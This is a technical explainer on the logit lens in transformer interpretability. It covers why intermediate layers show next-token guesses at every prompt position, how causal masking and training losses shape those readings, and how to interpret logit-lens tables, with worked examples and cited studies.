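# Why intermediate transformer layers predict the next token, and how to read logit-lens output

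## What a logit lens shows, and why it looks odd

A language model passes text through a stack of layers and turns the last layer's output into a prediction of what comes next. The logit lens applies that final step to the outputs of earlier layers too, giving a predicted word for every layer at every position in the text. It is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations.

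Logit-lens output can look odd. For the prompt "The capital of France is Paris", several layers may show "Paris" in the column above "is", even though "Paris" is already the next word in the prompt. A reader who expects the layers to be processing the prompt's words will wonder why they predict one of them.

The logit lens often confuses newcomers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026) describes a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students tried it on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weights model. Participants were confused that the model makes a prediction at every position in the input, not only at the end, and an unplanned discussion of this took up much of the session.

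### From tokens to a prediction

The models in question are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has its own way of splitting: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". A position is a place in the resulting sequence, and position i holds the token t_i. For a researcher who examines position i, t_i is the current token, and t_{i+1}, the token that really follows in the text, is the actual next token. If every word of the running example makes one token, the prompt looks like this:

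| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | The | capital | of | France | is | Paris |
| Actual next token | capital | of | France | is | Paris | (none) |

The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on it keeps one vector at each position, and every layer adds its own output to that vector. This running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, express the sum as an equation. With h_i^ℓ for the residual stream at position i after layer ℓ, it reads:

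h_i^ℓ = h_i^{ℓ−1} + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each position it can draw on and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current position. A causal mask restricts each position to information from itself and earlier positions, so at "is", attention can draw on "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is", but not on "Paris". The feed-forward part of the layer, also called the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

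After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector, which rescales it to a standard size (layers also normalize their own inputs). It then unembeds the result by multiplying it by a matrix, W_U, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, which is where the lens gets its name. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one, and the token with the highest probability is the model's final prediction at that position.

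The model carries out these steps at every position, because training scores a prediction at each one. Given six tokens, it makes six predictions. A chat program uses only the last prediction to add a token to the text, then runs the model again, so its users never see the other five.

### The formula and the table

A logit lens takes normalization and unembedding and applies them to the residual stream after any layer ℓ:

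softmax(W_U · norm(h_i^ℓ))

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) derives this formula from the model's own output. The model computes that output by normalizing and unembedding the sum of h_i^ℓ and everything the later layers add to it. The lens sets those additions to zero, so a reading at layer 20 is the prediction the model would make if the layers after it contributed nothing.

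At the last layer there is nothing left to set to zero, so the lens gives the model's actual output by definition. We have to measure how far this agreement extends into earlier layers.

Descriptions of the lens differ in some details. Barez and colleagues give the formula without the normalization step. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a paper on how language models count characters, includes that step and takes readings twice in each layer, before attention and before the feed-forward part. Readers comparing two displays may want to check which variant each one uses.

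The readings form a table, with one row for each layer and one column for each position. Each cell usually shows the top-ranked token and is coloured by that token's score or probability. The phrase "the column above 'is'" refers to a layout with the prompt along the bottom and the layers stacked in order above it. Some tools swap the rows and columns, such as the interface that Lincroft and colleagues built, which has positions as rows and layers as columns.

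For the running example, a model with 48 layers gives 288 cells. Each cell comes from a ranking of the entire vocabulary, but the display normally prints only the top token. If "Paris" doesn't appear in a cell, it could rank second or forty-thousandth there.

An unsigned tutorial page, *The logit lens*, runs the technique in a web browser on a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with the prompt "The capital of France is". According to the page, the middle layers give mostly noise, and "Paris" rises in the ranking only in the last few layers. A single demonstration on a small model is weak evidence for where such a prediction usually appears. But it is relevant to the running example, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting the column above "is". The same model would therefore give the same column if the prompt went on to include "Paris".

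### The first observations, in 2020

The logit lens got its name from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The post examined the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide. It used a passage from the abstract of the paper on GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, and displayed two consecutive stretches of ten tokens each.

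Many of the early guesses were wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers predicted "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", they predicted "oreceptor", which later layers corrected to "oregressive". After "model with 175", they predicted "million". The real text has "billion", but the model's final prediction was a comma.

nostalgebraist described a general progression from nonsense in some very early layers, through guesses of the right part of speech or style, to better guesses. Not every column went through all of these phases.

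The post also tracked the rank that each layer gave to the model's final prediction. In most columns the final prediction was already among the leading candidates by the middle layers, even where another token still came first. A further measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

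The sum runs over all tokens v and is zero when the two distributions are identical. When p was the model's final output and q was a layer's reading, the divergence dropped abruptly after the first layer, then declined smoothly towards the last.

nostalgebraist was most surprised that the input seemed to disappear. After the first layer, the current token was almost never the lens's top reading. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so it uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to score output tokens. If the lens reads the vector for "France" before any layer has changed it, "France" should come out on top. nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to keep resembling the input, with a gradual change to the output somewhere in the middle, but concluded that GPT-2 immediately converts its inputs into something very different and spends the remaining layers refining a prediction.

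An addendum, prompted by two readers, weakened that conclusion. The plots measured how far each layer was from the final output, but nostalgebraist had read them as a path that moves sharply away from the input and then gradually approaches the output. KL divergence doesn't support that reading, because it changes when p and q are swapped and can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. A large drop in divergence from the output is therefore little evidence of how far a layer has moved from the input.

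The addendum therefore took the input as p. The input reading puts nearly all of its probability on the current token, so the divergence is roughly −log q(t_i), which is large when a layer gives the current token little probability. The jump after the first layer was still there, but far smaller than in the original plots. The current token often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands, in a vocabulary of 50,257. Its rank also depended on context. Three commas in the same passage changed rank across the layers in very different ways, and the rare word "plasma" in another test text held its rank unusually well.

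The original claim should therefore be narrower. In GPT-2, the current token quickly stops being the top-ranked token, but in many columns it still ranks well above most of the vocabulary. Even a low rank would not prove that the model had lost the token, because a vector can hold information that the logit lens does not turn into a high score. nostalgebraist included this caveat from the start.

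A few months before the post, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) reported a nearly opposite result using almost the same technique in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*. BERT is a transformer trained to restore missing tokens using the text on both sides of the gap. The researchers fed it complete sentences and passed the vectors from every layer through its pretrained output stage, which had previously received vectors only from the last layer. The decoded text mostly matched the input sentence. For most of the models they tested, more than 80 per cent of tokens at the intermediate layers came out correctly; BERT-large was an exception. A sentence from a film review, "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", came back word for word at layers 8 and 9, while the last layer turned "bittersweet" into "sadseet".

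The contrast between the two models fits their training, since BERT learns to output the token that belongs at the same position and GPT-2 the one that belongs at the next. The training difference is unlikely to be the full explanation. Kao and colleagues left the cause open and pointed out that BERT-base and BERT-large share the same basic structure but differ widely in how well their early layers reproduce the input.

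These early findings do not hold for all transformers. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, two models released after the post, the top reading is often the current token in more than half of the layers, so the inputs do not vanish there. The smooth convergence is not universal either. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in two 32-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, the plain logit lens almost never recovers the final token until the last phase of the computation. A different readout recovers it early, and learned lenses, which adjust the vector before the unembedding, also give different results.

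### Two meanings of "already in the prompt"

The puzzle about "Paris" arises partly because "already in the prompt" is ambiguous. It can mean that the predicted token is in the very next position, or that it occurred earlier in the text. These cases are quite different because the causal mask lets a position attend to earlier tokens but not to the next one.

In "The capital of France is Paris", the word "Paris" appears only after "is", so no information about it can reach the column above "is". Every cell in that column would stay the same if the prompt stopped after "is" or had "beautiful" in place of "Paris". If "Paris" shows up in that column, it must therefore come from the preceding words and what the model learned in training.

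Now suppose the prompt is "Paris is crowded in August. The capital of France is". "Paris" appears before the final "is", so attention can reach it, and the model may have copied the word. nostalgebraist's "plasma" text, which repeats a phrase, is another example.

Both descriptions can apply at once, as when the writer adds "Paris" to the end of the longer prompt. A reading of "Paris" above the final "is" could then reflect the earlier occurrence, learned knowledge about France, or some of each, and a reader can't tell which from the table alone. The "Paris" at the end certainly contributed nothing. Readers of such a table should look for possible sources to the left of the column and ignore everything to its right.

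### Two kinds of match

The claim that a layer "gets the next token right" is similarly ambiguous, because a cell can match the actual next token in the text or the model's final prediction. In the plots in *interpreting GPT*, an asterisk shows that the final prediction matches the text, and an outline around a cell shows that its token matches the final prediction. In the column above "175", the actual next token was "billion" and the final prediction was a comma, so an early cell with "million" matched neither.

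The following hypothetical readings for the column above "is" show the possible combinations. The actual next token is "Paris" in each case.

| Reading at a middle layer | Final prediction | Matches actual next token | Matches final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | yes | yes |
| Paris | a | yes | no |
| a | a | no | yes |
| London | Paris | no | no |

This distinction matters for the reports of smooth convergence in GPT-2, because the post's ranks and the KL divergences in its main plots compare each layer with the model's own output, whether or not that output was correct. A column scores as well for converging early on a wrong token as on the right one. At the last position of a prompt, no text follows, so a layer can only be compared with the model's final prediction.

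A cell may also contain a token that is neither the actual next token nor the model's final prediction at that position. Lincroft and colleagues show an example from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". At layer 40, above "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", the ten highest-ranked tokens include "Rome". The actual next token is "is", and the final prediction at that position is not among the ten. The model outputs "Rome" several positions later, at the end of the prompt.

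## Why the model predicts tokens the prompt already contains

A language model learns by predicting each token of its training texts from the tokens before it. It runs the same computation on a prompt, so it predicts the prompt's tokens too, even though nobody needs those predictions.

### One text, many exercises

Most of this learning happens in pretraining, when the model works through a huge collection of ordinary text. At each position it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The training program looks up the probability of the actual next token and takes its negative logarithm, which is the loss at that position. For a text of n tokens, the training loss is the average over positions:

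L = −(1/(n−1)) · Σ_{i=1}^{n−1} log p(t_{i+1} | t_1 … t_i)

The sum stops at n−1 because nothing follows the last token. One pass over a text of n tokens therefore gives n−1 prediction exercises. (Many models put a start marker before the text, which adds an exercise for the first word.)

The running example gives five exercises. The probabilities below are made up, and the logarithms are natural ones.

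| Tokens the model can use | Actual next token | Its probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | capital | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| The capital | of | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| The capital of | France | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| The capital of France | is | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| The capital of France is | Paris | 0.8 | 0.22 |

The average loss is 2.27. More than half of the total comes from the first exercise, because thousands of words can follow "The". If the text had "Lyon" instead of "Paris", and the model gave "Lyon" a probability of 0.01, the last row's loss would be 4.61 and the average would rise to 3.15.

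Training then changes the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its computation, to reduce the loss. At a single position, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of token v is p(v) − 1 if v is the actual next token, and p(v) otherwise. If the next token is "Paris", the derivative for "Paris" is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so training pushes its logit up a little. If the next token is "Lyon", the derivative is 0.8 for "Paris" and −0.99 for "Lyon", so training pushes the "Paris" logit down and the "Lyon" logit up, both by much more. In both cases, the next token affects only the loss, which is computed after the model makes its prediction.

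Every exercise starts from the real text. If the model's best guess after "France" is a comma, the next exercise still begins with "The capital of France is". This method, called teacher forcing, makes each exercise independent of the results of the others, so the hardware can calculate all of them at once. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) describes this parallelism as a major reason why models of this design train efficiently.

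### Swapping the next token

Because of the causal mask, changing the prompt's ending from "Paris" to "Lyon" doesn't change any reading in the column above "is". Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its token and position, so the vectors at positions 1 to 5 are the same in both prompts. At these positions, the first layer's attention can draw only on positions 1 to 5, and its feed-forward part uses only the vector at the position itself, so the vectors still match after the first layer. The same argument applies to every later layer. Normalization and unembedding work on one position at a time and add no new information.

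In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) define the mask as a rule that position i gives zero attention weight to position j whenever j is greater than i.

| Text | Final probabilities above "is" | Loss at "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris | Paris 0.8, Lyon 0.01 | 0.22 |
| The capital of France is Lyon | Paris 0.8, Lyon 0.01 | 4.61 |
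| The capital of France is | Paris 0.8, Lyon 0.01 | none |

Readers can try this in any logit-lens tool. Apart from small rounding differences between runs, the output for the two six-token prompts can differ only in the column above the swapped token, which contains predictions about what follows that token. The "Lyon" prompt is more useful for someone who suspects that the layers are repeating the prompt, because with the probabilities above, the last cell of that column shows "Paris", which isn't in the prompt.

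### What would happen without the mask

A reader of *interpreting GPT* reasonably objected in the comments that a model trained to output its input shifted by one place should become good at copying.

Without the causal mask, the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it. Attention at position i could put all its weight on position i+1 and copy that token's identity into the residual stream, and the unembedding could then give the token a high score. The loss would fall close to zero on any text, including "The capital of France is Lyon", and the model would not need to learn anything about France. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) likewise calls next-word prediction trivial for a model that has access to the following words.

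The copying rule would also be useless in practice, because a user needs a prediction only at the end of the prompt, where there is no next position to copy from.

The mask has to apply in every layer. If a single layer allowed attention to later positions, it could copy information about "Paris" into the vector at "is", and that information could stay in the residual stream until the output.

### What happens when someone uses the model

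When a user submits a prompt, the model processes all the prompt's positions in parallel, as in training, but without calculating a loss or updating its parameters. Generating the next token requires only the prediction at the last position, so some programs skip the unembedding at earlier positions to save time. They still compute the residual stream there because later positions use it, so a researcher can apply a logit lens to those positions.

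The model predicts the next token even when the prompt already contains it, because the model can't tell at any position whether another token follows. At position 5, for example, nothing indicates whether a sixth token exists, so the model can't make the prediction only when someone needs it.

The computation is also the same for text the model generated. Suppose a user types "The capital of France is" and the model adds "Paris". The program puts "Paris" at position 6 and runs the model there to get the next token. Programs usually store the intermediate results from positions 1 to 5 instead of recalculating them. This is safe because the causal mask prevents the new token from changing them.

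The logit-lens table for the finished six-token text is the same whether the model generated the last token, "Paris", or the user typed all six. "Paris" appears above "is" in both cases because the model predicts it at that position.

Chat models work this way too. Special tokens in their input separate the user's messages from the model's replies. These tokens can change the predictions that come after them, but the model runs the same layers on both sides.

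### Comparing training objectives

If the training loss explains what a model outputs at prompt positions, changing the loss should change those outputs. The table lists four training schemes and what each one trains the model to output at those positions.

| Training scheme | What position i can draw on | What the loss scores at position i |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Tokens up to i | The prediction of the token at i+1 |
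| Masked language modelling | The whole text, with some tokens replaced | At selected positions, the prediction of the original token at i |
| Prefix language modelling | The whole prompt | Nothing within the prompt |
| Response-only instruction tuning | Tokens up to i | Nothing within the prompt, although pretraining scored the token at i+1 |

BERT, the model that Kao and colleagues decoded layer by layer, is a **masked language model**. Training such a model usually involves selecting 15 per cent of the tokens in a text, replacing most of them with a mask symbol and some with random tokens, and leaving the rest unchanged. The model has to predict the original token at each selected position, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives it about 150 predictions to learn from, compared with 999 for next-token prediction. The model doesn't need a causal mask because this procedure usually removes the answer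 from the input.

The loss explanation implies that the top layers of such a model should represent the token at their own position. Kao and colleagues' results fit this, but BERT and GPT-2 differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison. For a cleaner comparison, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained six-layer transformers for next-token prediction, masked language modelling and translation, with the same training data, basic architecture and starting parameters.

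They then estimated how much information each layer's vectors contained about the current token. They collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, grouped them into 10,000 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between cluster and token, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the next-token model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer, while information about the next token grew. In the masked language model, information about the current token fell at first but rose in the top two layers.

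A second method gave very similar results. For each of 100 words, the researchers mixed 1,000 of its vectors with 9,000 vectors of words that a model might confuse with it, such as "are" and "was" for "is". They then checked how often a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word.

The masked language model and the next-token model differ in their attention as well as their loss, because the masked model could use the whole sentence and the next-token model only the words to the left. The translation model helps to separate these factors. Its encoder, which processes the source sentence, also uses the whole sentence, but no loss scores a token prediction at the encoder's positions. Information about the current token declined gently there, without the masked model's fall and recovery. This suggests that access to the whole sentence isn't enough to cause the recovery, and that the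 masked model's loss is responsible.

This may not apply to logit-lens tables, because the models were small and mutual information can capture information that the lens misses. Still, Voita and colleagues found that models with different objectives differed far more than models with the same objective and different random starting parameters, so random initialization is unlikely to explain the pattern.

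**Models that attend both ways within the prompt.** A prefix language model removes the causal mask from the prompt and keeps it for the continuation. For pretraining, Raffel and colleagues split each stretch of text at a random point and trained the model to predict the second part from the first. *SimVLM* (2021) and *PaliGemma* (2024), two models that produce text about images, use similar masking, with the image at the start of the prompt. *PaliGemma* applies the loss only to the output, and its paper notes that extending the loss to the prompt's text would require a causal mask there too.

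These models aren't trained to predict "Paris" at the position of "is", so there is no direct reason to expect the layers there to show a next-token guess. If a lens did show "Paris" there, the result would be harder to interpret, because attention could have copied the word from the next position. Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" in the prompt might change the lens output at "is" in every layer.

The experiments on these models mostly measure task performance. Raffel and colleagues compared a prefix model with a fully causal model of the same size and compute, both trained to restore missing stretches of text. The prefix model scored 78.94 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and the causal model scored 61.14. *PaliGemma* also performed clearly worse with a causal mask on the prompt. The mask therefore hurts performance when the whole input is available in advance, because early positions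 cannot use later ones. But these experiments don't measure what a lens would show at prompt positions, so the expectation above remains an inference from how these models are trained.

*PreDiff-LM* (2026) combines the two kinds of attention. It starts with the parameters of a next-token model and retrains them to fill in a masked target text. Target positions can attend to both the prompt and the target. Prompt positions cannot attend to the target, and they keep their causal mask because the pretrained parameters had learned to work with it. Swapping a later token would therefore leave earlier prompt columns unchanged in this model too. If those columns contained next-token guesses, they would probably be left over from the original training.

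### When tuning scores only the response

Instruction tuning matters most for everyday use of the lens, because many of the models people examine are chat models. After pretraining, developers train the model further on prompts paired with good responses, and usually leave the prompt out of the loss. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction tuning with open datasets, expresses this with a factor that switches the loss on and off:

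L = −Σ_j m_j · log p(t_j | t_1 … t_{j−1})

Here m_j is 1 if token j belongs to the response and 0 if it belongs to the prompt. Engineers call this loss masking. It changes which predictions count in training, but the model still makes a prediction at every position. Causal masking is a separate mechanism that limits which tokens a position can draw on.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons not to score the prompt during training. Scoring it wastes training signal on text the model will never have to write, and can lead the model to memorize prompts.

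Suppose a tuning example has "The capital of France is" as the prompt and "Paris" as the response. Only the prediction of "Paris" counts toward the loss. Pretraining rewarded the model for predicting "France" after "The capital of", and did so on a vast amount of text, but tuning does not. All positions share the same parameters, and tuning adjusts them only to improve predictions of the response. We should therefore expect the model to keep predicting prompt tokens, but somewhat less accurately.

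In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) measured the average log probability per token for prompts and responses, using Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B before and after tuning. Response-only tuning lowered the probabilities the models gave to prompt tokens. The probabilities of the responses barely changed, except in Mistral.

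The same researchers also tuned models with a loss that gave prompt tokens some weight. The models then assigned higher probabilities to prompt tokens, most clearly in Llama and Gemma. In Mistral, the best-performing setting gave the prompt no weight, and the change was negligible. These results are the most direct support for the loss explanation, but part of the improvement may be memorization because the measurements used prompts from the tuning data.

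A different experiment shows that chat models can still predict what users write. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, gave chat models only the markers that open a user's turn. Llama-3-Instruct continued with a plausible user query, and the researchers collected 4 million queries this way. They report that the method works even when tuning masks the loss on prompts. They suggest that models implicitly memorize what prompts look like, but leave this for future research. Pretraining on web pages full of questions could also contribute. Whatever the cause, we should expect to find next-token guesses above a user's words in a chat model.

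Developers differ in how much they count the prompt in the training loss, and a reader usually can't tell what was done for a particular chat model. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) describes a setting called the prompt loss weight, which runs from 0 (the prompt doesn't count) to 1 (it counts as much as the response). OpenAI's fine-tuning service used a default of 0.01 until the company removed the setting in January 2024.

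Researchers disagree about which weight is best:

- Huerta-Enochian and Ko trained 60 models with ten different weights. They found a statistically significant effect only for the dataset whose responses were much shorter than its prompts, where the best weight was about 0.24.
- Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, gave the prompt full weight, apart from template markers. This helped most with long prompts and short responses, or with few training examples. On one dataset, the model's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 4.42 to 9.78 per cent. They attribute the gains to less overfitting, which sits awkwardly with the worry that scoring prompts encourages memorization.
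- Chatterjee and colleagues tried 35 combinations of prompt and response weights on 15 pairs of models and datasets. Response-only tuning at full weight was never the best, and the best combination beat it by 6.55 per cent on average.

The last result is weaker than it seems because it compares one setting with the best of 35, chosen using the same benchmarks. Even if all 35 were equally good, any given one would come first only about once in 35 comparisons, and the winner would look better than average by luck. But some individual gains reach about 20 per cent, so luck is unlikely to explain everything.

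### What the loss doesn't explain

The training loss explains why a model outputs a next-token prediction at every position. But the loss scores only the last layer's output, so it doesn't determine what a logit lens will show at an intermediate layer such as layer 20. Models trained with the same kind of loss differ a lot in what the lens shows there.

In GPT-2, the current token almost always lost first place after the first layer. Lys and colleagues found a different result in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They used 1,000 sequences from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and checked at each layer whether the lens's top five tokens included the current token or the actual next token. The current token appeared more often until around layer 17, after which the next token did. Other similarity measures showed a comparable switch in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, at different depths.

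One example comes from an article about the Fourier transform that contains the words "musical chord into". The column above "musical" showed "musical" up to layer 20 and then changed to "instrument", a sensible guess that didn't match the text. The column above "chord" started with "chord", changed to "itself", and reached the correct "into" at layer 18. Both columns ended with a next-token prediction, as we would expect from the loss, but neither showed one for most of the layers.

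## Why the guess appears before the last layer

A logit lens often shows a sensible next-token guess many layers before the final output, even though the training loss measures only that output. The main reason is that all the layers add to the same vector. A middle layer can therefore directly raise the score of a token such as "Paris", and training can directly strengthen that effect.

### Why layers tend to use the same directions

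The unembedding matrix holds one vector, w_v, for each token v. Apart from normalization, the token's logit is the dot product of w_v with the residual-stream vector after the last layer. So the further that residual-stream vector extends in the direction of w_Paris, the higher the logit for "Paris".

The last residual-stream vector is the input vector h_0 plus the updates u_1 to u_L that the layers added. The logit therefore splits into one term per layer:

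logit of v = w_v · h_0 + w_v · u_1 + … + w_v · u_L

If layer 20 adds a vector that points along w_Paris, the final score of "Paris" goes up even if no later layer uses that vector. The lens at layer 20 adds up the terms through u_20, so its score for "Paris" already includes the increase. Normalization complicates the sum because it rescales the whole vector. Most current models normalize a copy of the residual stream at the start of each attention or feed-forward step and leave the running sum unchanged. Belrose and colleagues point out that the logit lens mainly suits this design.

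Training works back along the same route. Again without normalization, the derivative of the loss with respect to the last vector is

g = Σ_v p(v) · w_v − w_next

where w_next belongs to the actual next token. Training moves the vector against g, towards w_next and away from the tokens the model wrongly favoured. For an earlier layer ℓ, the derivative is g plus terms that pass through the layers after ℓ. The g appears on its own because a small change to h_ℓ reaches the end of the model unaltered, unless later layers react to it. Layers 5 and 40 thus get the same direct push towards w_Paris whenever "Paris" comes next.

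The remaining terms can be larger than g and point in a different direction. They train a layer to produce whatever helps the layers above it, which may not resemble a prediction.

GPT-2 and Gemma tie their input and output embeddings, so the vector that enters the first layer at "France" is w_France itself. In a model with separate matrices, a token's input and output vectors can be unrelated. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared them in an untied version of OLMo-1B. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular, was 0.012. The best linear map from one matrix to the other raised the average only to 0.574.

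The same researchers found that the early layers were further from the final prediction with tying than without it. They trained a tuned lens, which corrects each layer's vector with a learned map before the unembedding, on tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. At the input layer, the remaining divergence from the final output was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one, and the gap narrowed only gradually over the early layers.

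The paper's explanation is that gradients from the output side dominate the shared matrix early in training, so the first layers receive input vectors better suited to prediction than to processing. Strengthening the gradients from the input side moved the matrix back towards an input matrix, which supports this account. But the two OLMo versions also differ in their training data, so tying may not cause the whole gap. Tying explains why the logit lens can show the current token at the bottom of a column, but it explains much less about the next-token guess further up.

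### A two-dimensional example

A model with two tokens, a two-number residual stream and no normalization shows how a guess can emerge before the last layer. Token A's unembedding vector is (1, 0) and token B's is (0, 1), so A's logit is the first number in the stream and B's is the second. The stream starts at (2, 0), and each of four layers adds (−0.5, 0.75).

| After layer | State | Probability of A | Probability of B | Lens reading |
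|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 | A |
| 1 | (1.5, 0.75) | 0.68 | 0.32 | A |
| 2 | (1, 1.5) | 0.38 | 0.62 | B |
| 3 | (0.5, 2.25) | 0.15 | 0.85 | B |
| 4 | (0, 3) | 0.05 | 0.95 | B |

The reading flips at layer 2 because the running total happens to cross over there. Layer 2 does nothing that the other layers don't do. Likewise, a sudden change of token in a logit-lens table can result from a steady change in the scores.

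Suppose layer 2 also rotates the state 90 degrees clockwise, which sends (x, y) to (y, −x). The state after layer 2 is (1.5, −1), and the lens gives A a probability of 0.92, higher than after layer 1. Layer 3 rotates the state back and adds its usual (−0.5, 0.75), which gives (0.5, 2.25) as before. Layer 4 still ends at (0, 3), so the model's output is the same.

After layer 2, the state still determined that B was ahead, but in coordinates that the unembedding doesn't use. The residual architecture allows this because both turns are ordinary additions, of (0, −1.75) at layer 2 and (−1, 3.25) at layer 3. nostalgebraist raised the same possibility in *interpreting GPT*, imagining a model that rotates its vectors at every layer and computes exactly what GPT-2 computes. The architecture makes readable guesses likely but doesn't guarantee them.

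### The weight-decay argument

Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step and is almost the same as adding the sum of their squares to the loss. *interpreting GPT* uses weight decay to explain why the layers change the prediction gradually. If one layer makes a change of length c, the squared length is c². If n layers each make an equal share of the change, the squared lengths add up to n · (c/n)² = c²/n, so a penalty on squares favours many small steps.

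In the example, a single step from (2, 0) to (0, 3) has a squared length of 13, while the squared lengths of four equal steps add up to 3.25. For the updates at layers 2 and 3, the squared lengths add up to 1.625 without the quarter-turn and 14.625 with it, nine times as much. But weight decay penalizes parameters, not updates, so the comparison holds only to the extent that larger updates need larger parameters.

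As nostalgebraist noticed, GPT-2's sudden loss of the current token after the first layer doesn't fit the argument well. One commenter replied that the input vector is a poor prediction because it is based on a single word, so a jump is natural when the first layer adds hundreds of words of context. This is plausible for GPT-2, but we would then expect the same jump in other models, and some don't have it.

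*Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space* (Gai and Zhang, 2021) tested the argument most directly, using image classifiers. It showed that if the weights and activations stay within certain size limits, the weight-decay penalty sets an upper bound on the "energy" of the path from input to output. A straight path at constant speed has the least energy. Gai and Zhang then measured how straight the paths were, using a score that is 1 for a straight line and higher for a winding one.

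On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, a residual network with weak weight decay scored 1.12. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs, stronger weight decay lowered the score to about 2.2 for residual networks and about 6.1 for networks without residual connections. Weight decay and residual connections both appear to straighten the path, at least in small classifiers. The mathematical result is weaker than the measurements, because lowering an upper bound on the energy doesn't necessarily lower the energy itself.

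For language models, the evidence is indirect:

- *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) applied the straightness score to trained and randomly initialized language models. Gai and Zhang cite it as finding that models with straighter paths tend to perform better. A comparison of trained and untrained models can't separate weight decay from the rest of training.
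- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes experiments that varied only the weight decay. More of it gave representations that a linear classifier separates more easily, attention matrices of lower rank, and less overfitting. None of these effects tells us whether a next-token guess develops gradually.
- Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured how similar the residual stream is at different layers of 16 language models. In 15 of them, the layers were more alike than they would be if every layer added something unrelated to the rest. Most of the difference came from similarity between the updates, as one would expect if layers share out a task.

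The similarity measure in the last study ignores rotations. If layer 2 in the example rotated the state by the same 90 degrees for every text, the measure wouldn't change, but the lens reading would go from B to A. The study therefore supports the idea of gradual change, but it can't show that layers use the unembedding's directions. A better test would train the same language model with several strengths of weight decay and compare the lens readings layer by layer.

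Weight decay may also limit how much the later layers change the residual stream's direction. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, note that the stream gets longer as layers add to it, so an update of fixed size changes its direction less and less. Later layers could compensate with larger weights, but weight decay discourages that. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's update relative to the stream dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. This drop doesn't fit the even division of work that the original argument suggests.

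### From the current token to the next

Lys and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B switches from matching the input to matching the output around layer 17. The switch wasn't smooth, and many columns showed nothing meaningful in between. If the layers changed the prediction gradually and always used the unembedding's directions, a column would pass smoothly from the current token to the next-token guess.

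In the article about the Fourier transform, the column above "into" showed "into" in the first layers. From layer 7 it contained strings such as "AnchorStyles" and "AddTagHelper", which look like names from program code. Layers 18 to 20 showed "individual" and "separate", and the column ended with "its", although the next word in the text is "the".

A layer can show an odd token in the logit lens even when its computation is ordinary. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that most of the logit lens's top readings in early layers fall outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. This is probably because the rest of the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a reading with little meaning will usually be one of them. Trained lenses find sensible predictions in earlier layers than the logit lens does, which suggests that the readout causes at least some of the unreadable results.

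The result of a top-five test depends on the cutoff, so Lys and colleagues also used a continuous measure. They placed each residual-stream vector on the line between the embedding of the current token (0) and that of the next token (1). This measure confirmed the switch in Gemma, Llama and Mistral. Within a single text, the switch happened at different layers for different positions.

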